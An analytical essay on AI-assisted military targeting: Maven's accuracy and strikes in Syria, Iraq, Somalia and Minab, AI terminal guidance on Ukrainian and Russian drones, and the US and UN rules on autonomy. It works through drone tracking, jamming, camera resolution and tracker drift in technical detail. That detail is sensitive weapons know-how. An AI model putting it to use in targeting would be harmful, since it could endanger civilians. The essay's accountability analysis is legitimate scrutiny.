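The clearest comparison of Maven with people comes from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that the software correctly identified objects about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which cites these figures, adds that the training data emphasised deserts and that the software did worse elsewhere.

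*The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, gives a different account. It lists snow, dense foliage and decoys as obstacles, but reports that accuracy can also fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. Both accounts can be right if accuracy depends on how much a scene differs from the training images, whether or not it is a desert. Manson's figures for the first models are consistent with this explanation. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept, gives them as below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

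These numbers are not a reliable measure of Maven's accuracy today. The 18th Airborne Corps and its contractors developed and tested the software in 90-day cycles. Probasco reports that when soldiers noticed the algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, they went to the developers, who improved it. The current software is probably better, but it is hard for an outsider to find out how much better because the programme has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years.

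The figures also don't include how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as military, the error that matters most to people on the road. A program that identifies 60% of military vehicles could wrongly flag almost no civilian vehicles or a great many.

The 2024 figures do suggest why an army would want software that is worse than its analysts. Suppose they are the shares of objects that the analysts and the software each find, and that the software is no more likely to miss an object the analysts missed than any other. The software would then find 60% of the 16% that the analysts miss, and together they would find about 94%. That would help anyone searching a large area, but the gain comes from acting on whatever either of them finds, whereas a safeguard for civilians needs both to agree before a vehicle becomes a target.

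### Barisha, October 2019

In late October 2019, US special forces raided a compound near the Syrian village of Barisha to get Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an Intercept article published jointly with Airwars, reconstructs what happened about 300 metres away. The account of Maven's role comes from Manson's book, and the survivor's story comes from his interviews with NPR.

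A man named Barakat was on his way home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. As the men's vehicle headed south through the village, Maven's software detected it after the people watching had missed it. The ground commander called in an attack that killed Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand.

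On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If the three men were the farm labourers Barakat described, the error was in how people interpreted the detection.

The odds rule from the Kabul case shows that detecting a vehicle gives little information about the people inside. If a detector picks out 90% of moving vehicles whoever is in them, *r* is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1, and the detection leaves the odds unchanged. Even perfect classification of the vehicle's type would have added little, since fighters and olive workers may well drive the same kind of van.

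A commander would reasonably have given some weight to the place and time. A vehicle moving near a raid could be carrying reinforcements who might kill soldiers on the ground. But people also drive through a village on their way home from work. To tell the two apart, the crew needed evidence such as whether the vehicle turned towards the compound, reacted to the helicopters, or carried anyone with a weapon. Maven had found what US targeting doctrine calls an "emerging target", which still had to be positively identified.

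The vehicle may even have looked more threatening because it appeared unexpectedly in the middle of a raid, and it was unexpected only because the cameras were pointing elsewhere. For the three men, the combination of person and machine was more dangerous than people alone, who would presumably have let them drive past.

The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. After an investigation by NPR, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results. The public doesn't know what the software displayed, whether an analyst studied the picture before the commander acted, or how much time there was. The Barisha case shows that having a person make the final decision is not enough to protect people in a vehicle if that person has little more than a detection to go on, but without those details it can't show that human review fails in general.

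### A death in Iraq and a missing record

A published review might not have mentioned Maven anyway. Airwars has examined hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none had looked into the technology used in choosing the target.

On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old Iraqi student who was standing a few metres away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

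When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication" of its use at any point in the targeting, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The second answer undermines the first. It also means al-Rawi's death can't count as evidence of a fault in the software, or even of a misidentification, since the crew may have identified the car correctly.

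The missing information wouldn't be expensive to keep. For each strike, the platform could store the software's label and score, the reviewer's answer, the time each took and the image both were given. Investigators could then work out which judgement was wrong, and testers could count how often reviewers caught the software's false positives in real operations.

### Strikes and deaths in Somalia

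Airwars has recorded alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the figures, from which the deaths per strike can be calculated.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
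| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If the average death toll per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher average toll per strike.

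Chance alone could have produced that higher toll. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Assuming the strikes were independent, the 95% interval for the change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

Changes in US policy are a more obvious explanation than Maven. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not kill or injure civilians. The Nation's *Death From Above* describes other changes. US forces could now attack anyone they deemed a member of the militant group Al Shabaab, even if the person posed no threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack, officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes,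 and the military made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could raise the number of strikes and civilian deaths.

The looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes some months under them. A better test would split the record into three periods, divided at March 2017 and December 2017. If civilian harm jumped in the spring and then stayed level, the new rules would be the more likely cause. If it rose again in the winter, Maven would warrant closer study, though other changes might still explain the rise.

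Even the winter date is a poor marker of Maven's use, because the special operators disconnected the software soon after it arrived. Some of the strikes in the right-hand column therefore probably did not involve it. The Intercept itself says that establishing AI's role in a large enough sample of cases is "nigh impossible".

Official figures are of little use here. The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About* reports that US Africa Command admitted to killing four civilians in Somalia in more than 13 years. All four died in 2018 and 2019, after Maven's arrival. Airwars counts at least 79 civilian deaths in roughly the same two years. It relies partly on local news and social media, which can overstate or understate deaths, but such a wide gap suggests the command missed or dismissed many of them. The looser standards may also have led the command to count more dead civilians as combatants,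 a concern experts raised with The Intercept in 2020.

Deaths in Somalia rose by every measure in the table, so the data don't support the claim that Maven protected civilians. They also don't show that Maven killed anyone. The toll might have been higher still without the software, but nobody has produced evidence of this, and these data are poorly suited to detecting such an effect.

In Manson's book, Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, describes Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there, which may have been true for the programme but hardly for people on Somali roads.

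### The case for Maven

Maven's defenders argue that people make terrible mistakes and that software could prevent some of them. Kraus reports that one team member saw US forces mistakenly attack their own side in 2011 and insisted years later that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot". Another blamed resistance at Google for the deaths in the Kabul strike, which US forces carried out without Maven. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to protecting civilians in war.

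The argument is plausible for some errors. A map that marks friendly troops in blue could well stop someone from firing on them, and an algorithm that finds a person in the bushes could also find a child in a courtyard. Kraus makes a similar point in reply to a former Google engineer who complained that people say AI will save lives without explaining how.

The same team member also claimed that "the machine can't be worse than a human," which is much too strong. In the 2024 tests, the machine was worse by 24 percentage points. In the Kabul case, the inquiry found that the main failure was a false belief about who was driving, which a better detector probably would not have corrected.

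Defenders of Maven also cite its efficiency. Using Maven, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff, according to Probasco. A force could use that gain to check each target more thoroughly, but Kraus warns that easier targeting may lead it to strike more targets. If software halved the share of strikes that harm civilians while the number of strikes tripled, the number of harmful strikes would rise by half, even though a comparison of error rates would show an improvement.

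### The Minab school strike

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 raised these questions in Congress. Lyngaas reported for CNN that the US military used AI more in this war than in any before it, including to flag potential targets. On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Estimates of the death toll range from about 150 to 175, and most of the dead were children. A UN mission put the number at 157.

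A preliminary US inquiry soon blamed outdated targeting data, according to press reports cited in a letter to the defense secretary from three members of Congress (Jacobs, Ansari and Crow, 2026). Nobody had confirmed any role for AI at that stage. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the military used AI to sift data but humans made the final targeting decisions.

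In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the investigation as finding that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike. The newsletter is openly partisan, and its headline goes well beyond its text.

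凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese news report apparently based on the same investigation, gives more detail. US intelligence had classified the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence on potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

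If that account is right, the over-reliance seems to have come from staff taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was current, and had little to do with image recognition. This is the less familiar form of automation bias, in which people miss problems that the machine does not flag. Nobody has reported that an algorithm labelled a school as a barracks. A school that the database lists as a military site won't get a blue outline on the map, however good the software is.

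Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). That could mean that an algorithm picked the site or that the platform passed on an old entry made by people. The retired general David Petraeus, who was not part of the inquiry, said in October that AI helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. In late October the Pentagon still hadn't published its findings, and AI's role remained unresolved.

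Somebody had to compare the old entry with a recent picture, and there were also fewer people whose job that was. *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*, published by Senator Kelly's office, quotes his understanding that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had gone from ten people to one. It is unknown whether a full team would have caught the error.

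Cooper told the Senate in May that a US bomb may have destroyed the school. He said it was the only incident of civilian casualties he knew of in more than 13,600 strikes, but human rights groups and journalists have documented others, according to a New York Times report in the Miami Herald. At the rate Airwars recorded in Somalia after 2017, 13,600 strikes would have harmed civilians more than 2,700 times. The two wars are too different for that number to serve as an estimate for Iran, but a single incident is so far below it that poor counting by the military is the more likely explanation.

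Congress has had trouble finding out more. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the results of its inquiry (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN reported the same month that the military had delayed a separate intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post (*Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, told NOTUS that Congress lacked the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes, and that he wasn't looking for that much detail (*House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*).

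### Can people check targets at machine speed?

On 16 September 2026, three days before the Bloomberg findings came out, the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, the Carnegie Endowment, Human Rights Watch, a university ethics centre and a governance institute. Witnesses warned that human approval may not guarantee human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

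Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (June 2026) argues that AI lets armed forces attack at a speed and scale that can make meaningful precautions impossible. It adds that a force which deliberately shortens the time for checking targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems the right reading of the duty to do everything feasible, since otherwise a commander could escape the duty by hurrying.

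Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would let firing units make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. According to Airwars, by 2025 the head of the agency that runs Maven was saying the system could already do this. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. If two people had to judge each target independently, they would have 36 seconds each. An Israeli intelligence officer quoted by Airwars spent 20 seconds on each target suggested by another AI system, and said he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

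A trained analyst can probably tell a tank from a bus in a clear picture in 72 seconds, but that isn't enough time to watch where a van goes, wait for a gap in the smoke or find out who works at a compound. Those checks are the most likely to save someone like Barakat.

The Minab strike fits the argument about speed less well than many critics assume. The school was a fixed building, the missiles hit it on the day the war began, and the pictures that showed a football pitch were about eight years old, so there had been time to look, however fast the campaign moved. If 20 analysts spent ten minutes checking each target against a recent satellite picture, they could cover a campaign of 13,600 strikes in about 14 eight-hour days. Moving vehicles are harder because nobody can check them in advance and the chance to strike may last only minutes.

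## Human review of AI-guided drones in Ukraine

The operator of a small attack drone in Ukraine often has only seconds to check a moving vehicle, while a crew using Maven may have a few minutes. The operator may also lose the video feed before the drone reaches its target. Russia and Ukraine have both put recognition software on drones so that they can finish an attack after the feed is lost. In those attacks, a person has to catch any misidentification before the feed cuts out, when the vehicle is still far away and small on the screen.

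### Why the software moved onto the drone

Many of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which carry a camera and explosives. The operator steers by live video and flies the drone into the target. Separate radio links carry the video and the commands. Jammers can drown out these links, and hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends. Some drones instead trail a fibre-optic cable, which avoids both problems and lets the operator watch until impact.

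Other drones use last-stage guidance. A person picks the target, the software puts a "digital lock" on it, and the drone follows it for the last several hundred metres, even under heavy jamming, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*.

A typical tracking program stores the appearance of whatever is inside the box the operator draws. In each new video frame, it searches nearby for the closest match, moves the box there and updates the stored appearance, because the vehicle looks bigger as the drone approaches. The program doesn't need to classify what it tracks, so it will follow a bus as readily as a tank unless the developers have added a separate classifier.

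UNITED24 Media relays a claim that AI-assisted targeting makes inexperienced operators up to four times more effective. "Effective" presumably refers to how often they hit the vehicles they choose, not how well they choose them. Suppose a novice hits the chosen vehicle on 10 flights out of 100, and one in ten of the chosen vehicles is civilian. The novice then hits one civilian vehicle. If software quadruples the hits but the novice chooses no more carefully, the novice hits four civilian vehicles.

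### The last moment at which a person can intervene

When a person can still prevent a mistaken strike depends on which radio link fails first.

| Stage | Can the operator see the target? | Can the operator correct or cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying towards the vehicle | Yes | Yes |
| Locking the software onto it | Yes | Yes |
| Drone follows it, both links working | Yes | Yes, if the design allows it |
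| Video link lost | No | Only blindly |
| Command link lost | Yes | No |
| Both links lost | No | No |

A crew can therefore count only on the review before the lock. At an assumed speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a drone covers the last 300 m in 12 seconds. If both links hold, the operator can use those seconds to look again. If jamming cuts the links at 300 m, the operator has to rely on what was visible from that distance.

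That may not be much. The next table applies the Johnson criteria to a truck 2.5 m wide, viewed by a hypothetical camera with a picture 1,280 pixels wide and a 90-degree field of view.

| Distance | Time to impact | Pixels across the truck | What an observer has an even chance of doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 20 s | 3.2 | Detecting something |
| 300 m | 12 s | 5.3 | Detecting something |
| 200 m | 8 s | 8 | Recognising a vehicle |
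| 125 m | 5 s | 12.8 | Telling friend from foe |

With this camera, an operator who loses the link at 300 m never sees the truck clearly enough to identify it. Haze would make the view worse. A lens covering 30 degrees would give 12.8 pixels at about 470 m, but the operator would see much less of the road while steering. A second drone with a zoom lens could help more, if someone is watching its video and can contact the operator in time.

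### Roads where any moving vehicle may be a target

Civilians are in most danger near the front, where FPV drones can reach cars, yards and the roads between towns (Frontliner, *The drone sees its target*). These "kill zones" motivated Maksymov's truck classifier. In early 2025, UN monitors were already reporting drone strikes on people in cars, on buses and in the street (UN Geneva, 2025).

Movement is poor evidence that a vehicle is military, because civilians also have to drive. Even if most civilians had left a zone and 80% of the vehicles there were military, a crew that attacked every vehicle would hit one civilian vehicle for every four military ones. The civilians who remain are often the least able to leave. The Kyiv Independent reports that half of the people killed in front-line areas in March 2026 were elderly, and that drones struck some victims while they were walking.

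The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine counts civilian casualties by weapon. Its figures for three months show a rise in deaths.

| | Killed by short-range drones | Killed by all weapons | Drones' share of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 38 | 139 | 27% |
| March 2026 | 66 | 211 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 111 | 437 | 25% |

The January figures come from Ukrinform's *In January, drones cause more civilian casualties in Ukraine* (2025), which also reports that short-range drones injured 223 people. In July 2026 these drones injured 710, and Frontliner reports that the mission recorded more casualties from them that month than in any earlier one. Deaths from short-range drones nearly tripled between the two months, but their share of all deaths fell slightly because other weapons also killed more people. June had already been the worst month for civilians since 2022, with at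 least 293 killed and 1,990 injured by all weapons, according to UN News' *‘Hunted’ by drones* (2026).

UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025) reports that these attacks killed at least 395 people and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025. Russian attacks in Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties. The other 61 deaths and 282 injuries presumably happened mostly in Russian-occupied areas, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Russian forces.

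### Deliberate attacks and mistakes

Better recognition would not prevent a deliberate attack, because an operator who knowingly strikes a civilian has already identified the target correctly. Last-stage guidance might even make such an attack easier, since the tracker follows whatever the operator selects. *Russian drones deliberately target civilians in frontline areas*, an account of the UN mission's findings by Ukraine's state news agency, Ukrinform, describes the attacks in its title as deliberate.

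A second judgement could save lives when an operator mistakes a farmer's pickup for a military one but would have called off the strike with a clearer image or a correct label.

In many attacks, the crew may not know who is in the vehicle and may not try to find out. A classifier could identify the vehicle as probably a delivery van, but this would help only if commanders required the crew to act on the result. Attacking vehicles merely because they are moving is also hard to reconcile with the legal duty to verify targets.

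The UN counts victims by weapon, not by what the operator knew, so its totals can't show what share of deaths came from mistakes. The value of any safeguard depends heavily on that share. A safeguard that prevented 80% of fatal mistakes would have saved about 22 of the 111 people killed in July if mistakes caused 25% of the deaths, but only four or five if they caused 5%.

### What a Ukrainian developer says about review

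*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) starts with the Minab strike but also includes an interview with Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. In the version carried by Air Force Times, Matviyuk said that automatic targeting finds "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He added that it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open.

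This is a rough estimate of how many military targets the software misses. Like Maven's published accuracy figures, it doesn't show how often the software marks a civilian vehicle as military.

Matviyuk also said that a direct hit always follows the operator's command, "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Livingstone said it left the final strike decision to a person. The companies have an obvious reason to say so, but the practice is also sensible if the software misses half its targets.

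The value of the promised human decision depends on when the operator gives the command. If the operator gives it when the drone locks on at 300 m, a person has made the final decision, but the drone may still fly for 12 seconds during which nobody can change that decision. Matviyuk's company wants to use "the human element less and less" in the operator's job.

Training footage may create another problem. UNITED24 Media notes that much of the strength of Ukraine's AI programme comes from its huge stock of combat video. Video from attack drones probably contains far more vehicles that crews believed to be military than vehicles they recognised as civilian and left alone. If developers label vehicles according to what the crew believed, footage of a van struck by mistake will train the network to classify similar vans as military.

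### How far full autonomy had spread by late 2026

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War, a US research organisation, still judged that AI had not transformed the battlefield, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025). By January 2026, both sides were fielding drones that sometimes completed the last seconds of an attack alone, according to Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026). In those seconds, the drone is usually still following a target that a person chose. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukraine's use of AI as partial, improving functions such as recognition, tracking and navigation without making the whole system autonomous.

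Evidence that drones have chosen their own targets comes mainly from two cases. In one, a Ukrainian team reportedly sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 in what it called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their radio links, searched for targets with onboard AI and struck without any human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that they were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and that they killed two Russian soldiers.

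The claim that fully autonomous drones have killed in Ukraine comes from the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and the government in Kyiv hasn't confirmed it, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). A developer might exaggerate what a product can do. If the account is true, though, the test is alarming because a drone ordered to destroy everything would attack civilian targets even if it could identify them accurately.

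Physical evidence supports the second case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had directed the drone to that station. In the last stretch of the flight, the drone selected a target by itself, using software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there.

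Ukrainian experts had found small Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones that had no antennas for remote control. The computers alone prove little, because a drone also needs one to follow a target that a human has locked onto. The unencrypted data that researchers say they recovered is stronger evidence, including pictures of the terrain and code listing the categories of object to attack. These investigators were mostly on the Ukrainian side, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

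The Insider quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, calling this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. It should not be counted as a misidentification, because the software may have correctly recognised a propane tank. A better classifier would not have changed the fact that people chose to attack a petrol station, that the drone couldn't steer around a building, or that nobody could call it off.

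Autonomous attacks therefore seem to have happened, but not often. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists at the UN talks in November said armed forces had used drones able to strike independently in select instances, but had not rolled them out widely. AI is much more common in the final stage of strikes that people have planned, as Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) also notes.

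Two accounts in Small Wars Journal differ on what Ukraine's rules prohibit. One describes a ban on any AI in the final stage of interception, which doesn't fit the AI guidance already in use at that stage. The other describes a ban on "fully autonomous targeting" at that stage, which would still allow crews to let a drone follow a vehicle they had picked. The narrower ban is more plausible. But Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, according to CSIS, so the line between following a target and choosing one may be unclear.

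### Breaking off an attack, or drifting to another vehicle

A serious argument for giving the drone more recognition ability is that its camera gets the best view of the vehicle in the last few seconds, when jamming may have cut off the operator. At 50 m, the hypothetical camera above would put 32 pixels across the truck. A classifier could detect a company name or a row of passenger windows that nobody could have seen at 300 m, and the drone could break off the attack.

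The tracker can switch to the wrong truck if smoke hides the target for a second and a similar truck drives past, because the second truck may be the closest match in the next frame. The tracking box can also slide gradually off the target, which engineers call drift, because each update adds a little of the background to the stored appearance. An operator with a working link would probably notice and correct this, but once the link is lost, the drone will continue toward whatever is in the box.

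In a hypothetical example that combines the two arguments, operators lock onto 100 vehicles, including 10 civilian vehicles they mistake for military ones, and every drone hits something. The tracker drifts to another vehicle on 5% of flights, and 80% of the other vehicles nearby are civilian. The classifier would stop 90% of attacks on civilian vehicles that the drone drifts to. It would stop only 30% of attacks on the ones operators picked by mistake, because the software may also misclassify them as military.

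| | Civilian vehicles hit |
|---|---|
| Tracker never drifts, no classifier | 10 |
| Tracker drifts on 5% of flights, no classifier | 13.5 |
| Tracker drifts on 5% of flights, classifier can stop the attack | About 7 |

Based on these numbers, the classifier would be worth having, and it would correct the tracker's mistakes much better than the operator's. This result depends on allowing the classifier only to stop attacks. If it could also pick a replacement target, it could mistake any civilian vehicle in view for a military one, and no person would be left to reject that choice.

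Stopping an attack can also be dangerous. A drone that breaks off without a radio link still carries its explosives and has to come down somewhere. The three people in Zaporizhzhia died because a drone failed to reach its target. Developers would need a way to disarm the warhead or steer the drone to open ground, and an army would have to accept losing drones when the classifier mistook a military vehicle for a civilian one. The enemy could also exploit the rule by moving soldiers in delivery vans.

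Developers and their supporters cite two figures, "less than half of the targets" and "up to four times" more effective, but neither counts civilian vehicles, so they don't settle the argument. A useful trial would fly drones with dummy warheads at mixed groups of civilian and military trucks, cut the link at known distances, and record which vehicle each drone reached. Repeating the trial in fog and smoke would show whether the classifier still stopped the attacks it should.

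Combat gives developers little of this information. When the video ends before impact, the operator may not find out what the drone hit, and an explosion can destroy the drone's recordings. Small Wars Journal warns that autonomous systems may leave no operator logs or video that could be used to reconstruct an attack. The data recovered from Russian wreckage shows that some records do survive, but an army can't depend on its enemy to recover them and report the errors they reveal.

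### What the US directive requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. Its 2023 revision made the requirements for testing and review stricter and kept the central rule that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive governs US weapons and doesn't bind Ukraine or Russia, but it is a good indication of how precisely a military is willing to define the human role.

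"Appropriate" human judgement seems to be a loose standard, since it doesn't specify a number of seconds, a picture quality or a maximum error rate. An operator who studies a truck for a minute through a zoom lens exercises judgement, but arguably so does one who locks onto five blurry pixels. Small Wars Journal finds the wording especially unclear where the enemy is jamming radio links, and urges the Pentagon to specify when forces may take people out of the loop. The need for flexibility is a reason to set different limits for different weapons rather than none, since a system that shoots down incoming rockets can't wait a minute for an operator to study the target.

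### Where the United Nations talks stand

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent three years on a text about lethal autonomous weapons and adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised the text at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The text requires control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law, specifies how people exercise them, and requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects.

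The experts had to decide which weapons the text would cover. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the adoption in September, the chair explained that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to a UN transcript. He also distinguished between a specific group of targets that military personnel have chosen, such as one enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses.

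By that reading, the description would cover a drone that searches for anything resembling a propane tank, but probably not one that can only follow the truck its operator locked onto. It would seem to cover a drone with both modes as well, even on days when its crew chooses every target by hand. The distinction matters because a software update can give a drone that only follows targets the ability to search for them, without visibly changing the aircraft.

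Governments disagree about how much the agreed text requires. Turkey stated for the record that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control. Russia said each state should decide the forms of control for itself. Austria supported the report but complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among those that weakened the report, and counts 76 states in favour of negotiating a treaty.

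Those states did not get the negotiations they wanted at the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026. Countries agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives a campaigner's account of the last night. A proposal at about two in the morning was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were removed by half past three. Because the conference decides by consensus, any one country can block a stricter text again in 2028.

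The talks have mostly produced principles rather than measurable limits. In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) highlighted parts of the draft calling for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. All four are worth demanding of a drone that finishes its flight without human control, but a manufacturer can't test for reliability until someone decides how many civilian vehicles out of 1,000 the drone may wrongly attack, and in what weather.

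A limit on picture quality would be easier to write. Software could block a lock until the vehicle covered at least 13 pixels, roughly what the Johnson criteria require for identification. With the 90-degree camera, this would prevent locks beyond about 125 m. Jamming often starts before the drone gets that close, so crews would lose many of the attacks they wanted last-stage guidance for, and an army under attack would be tempted to switch the limit off.
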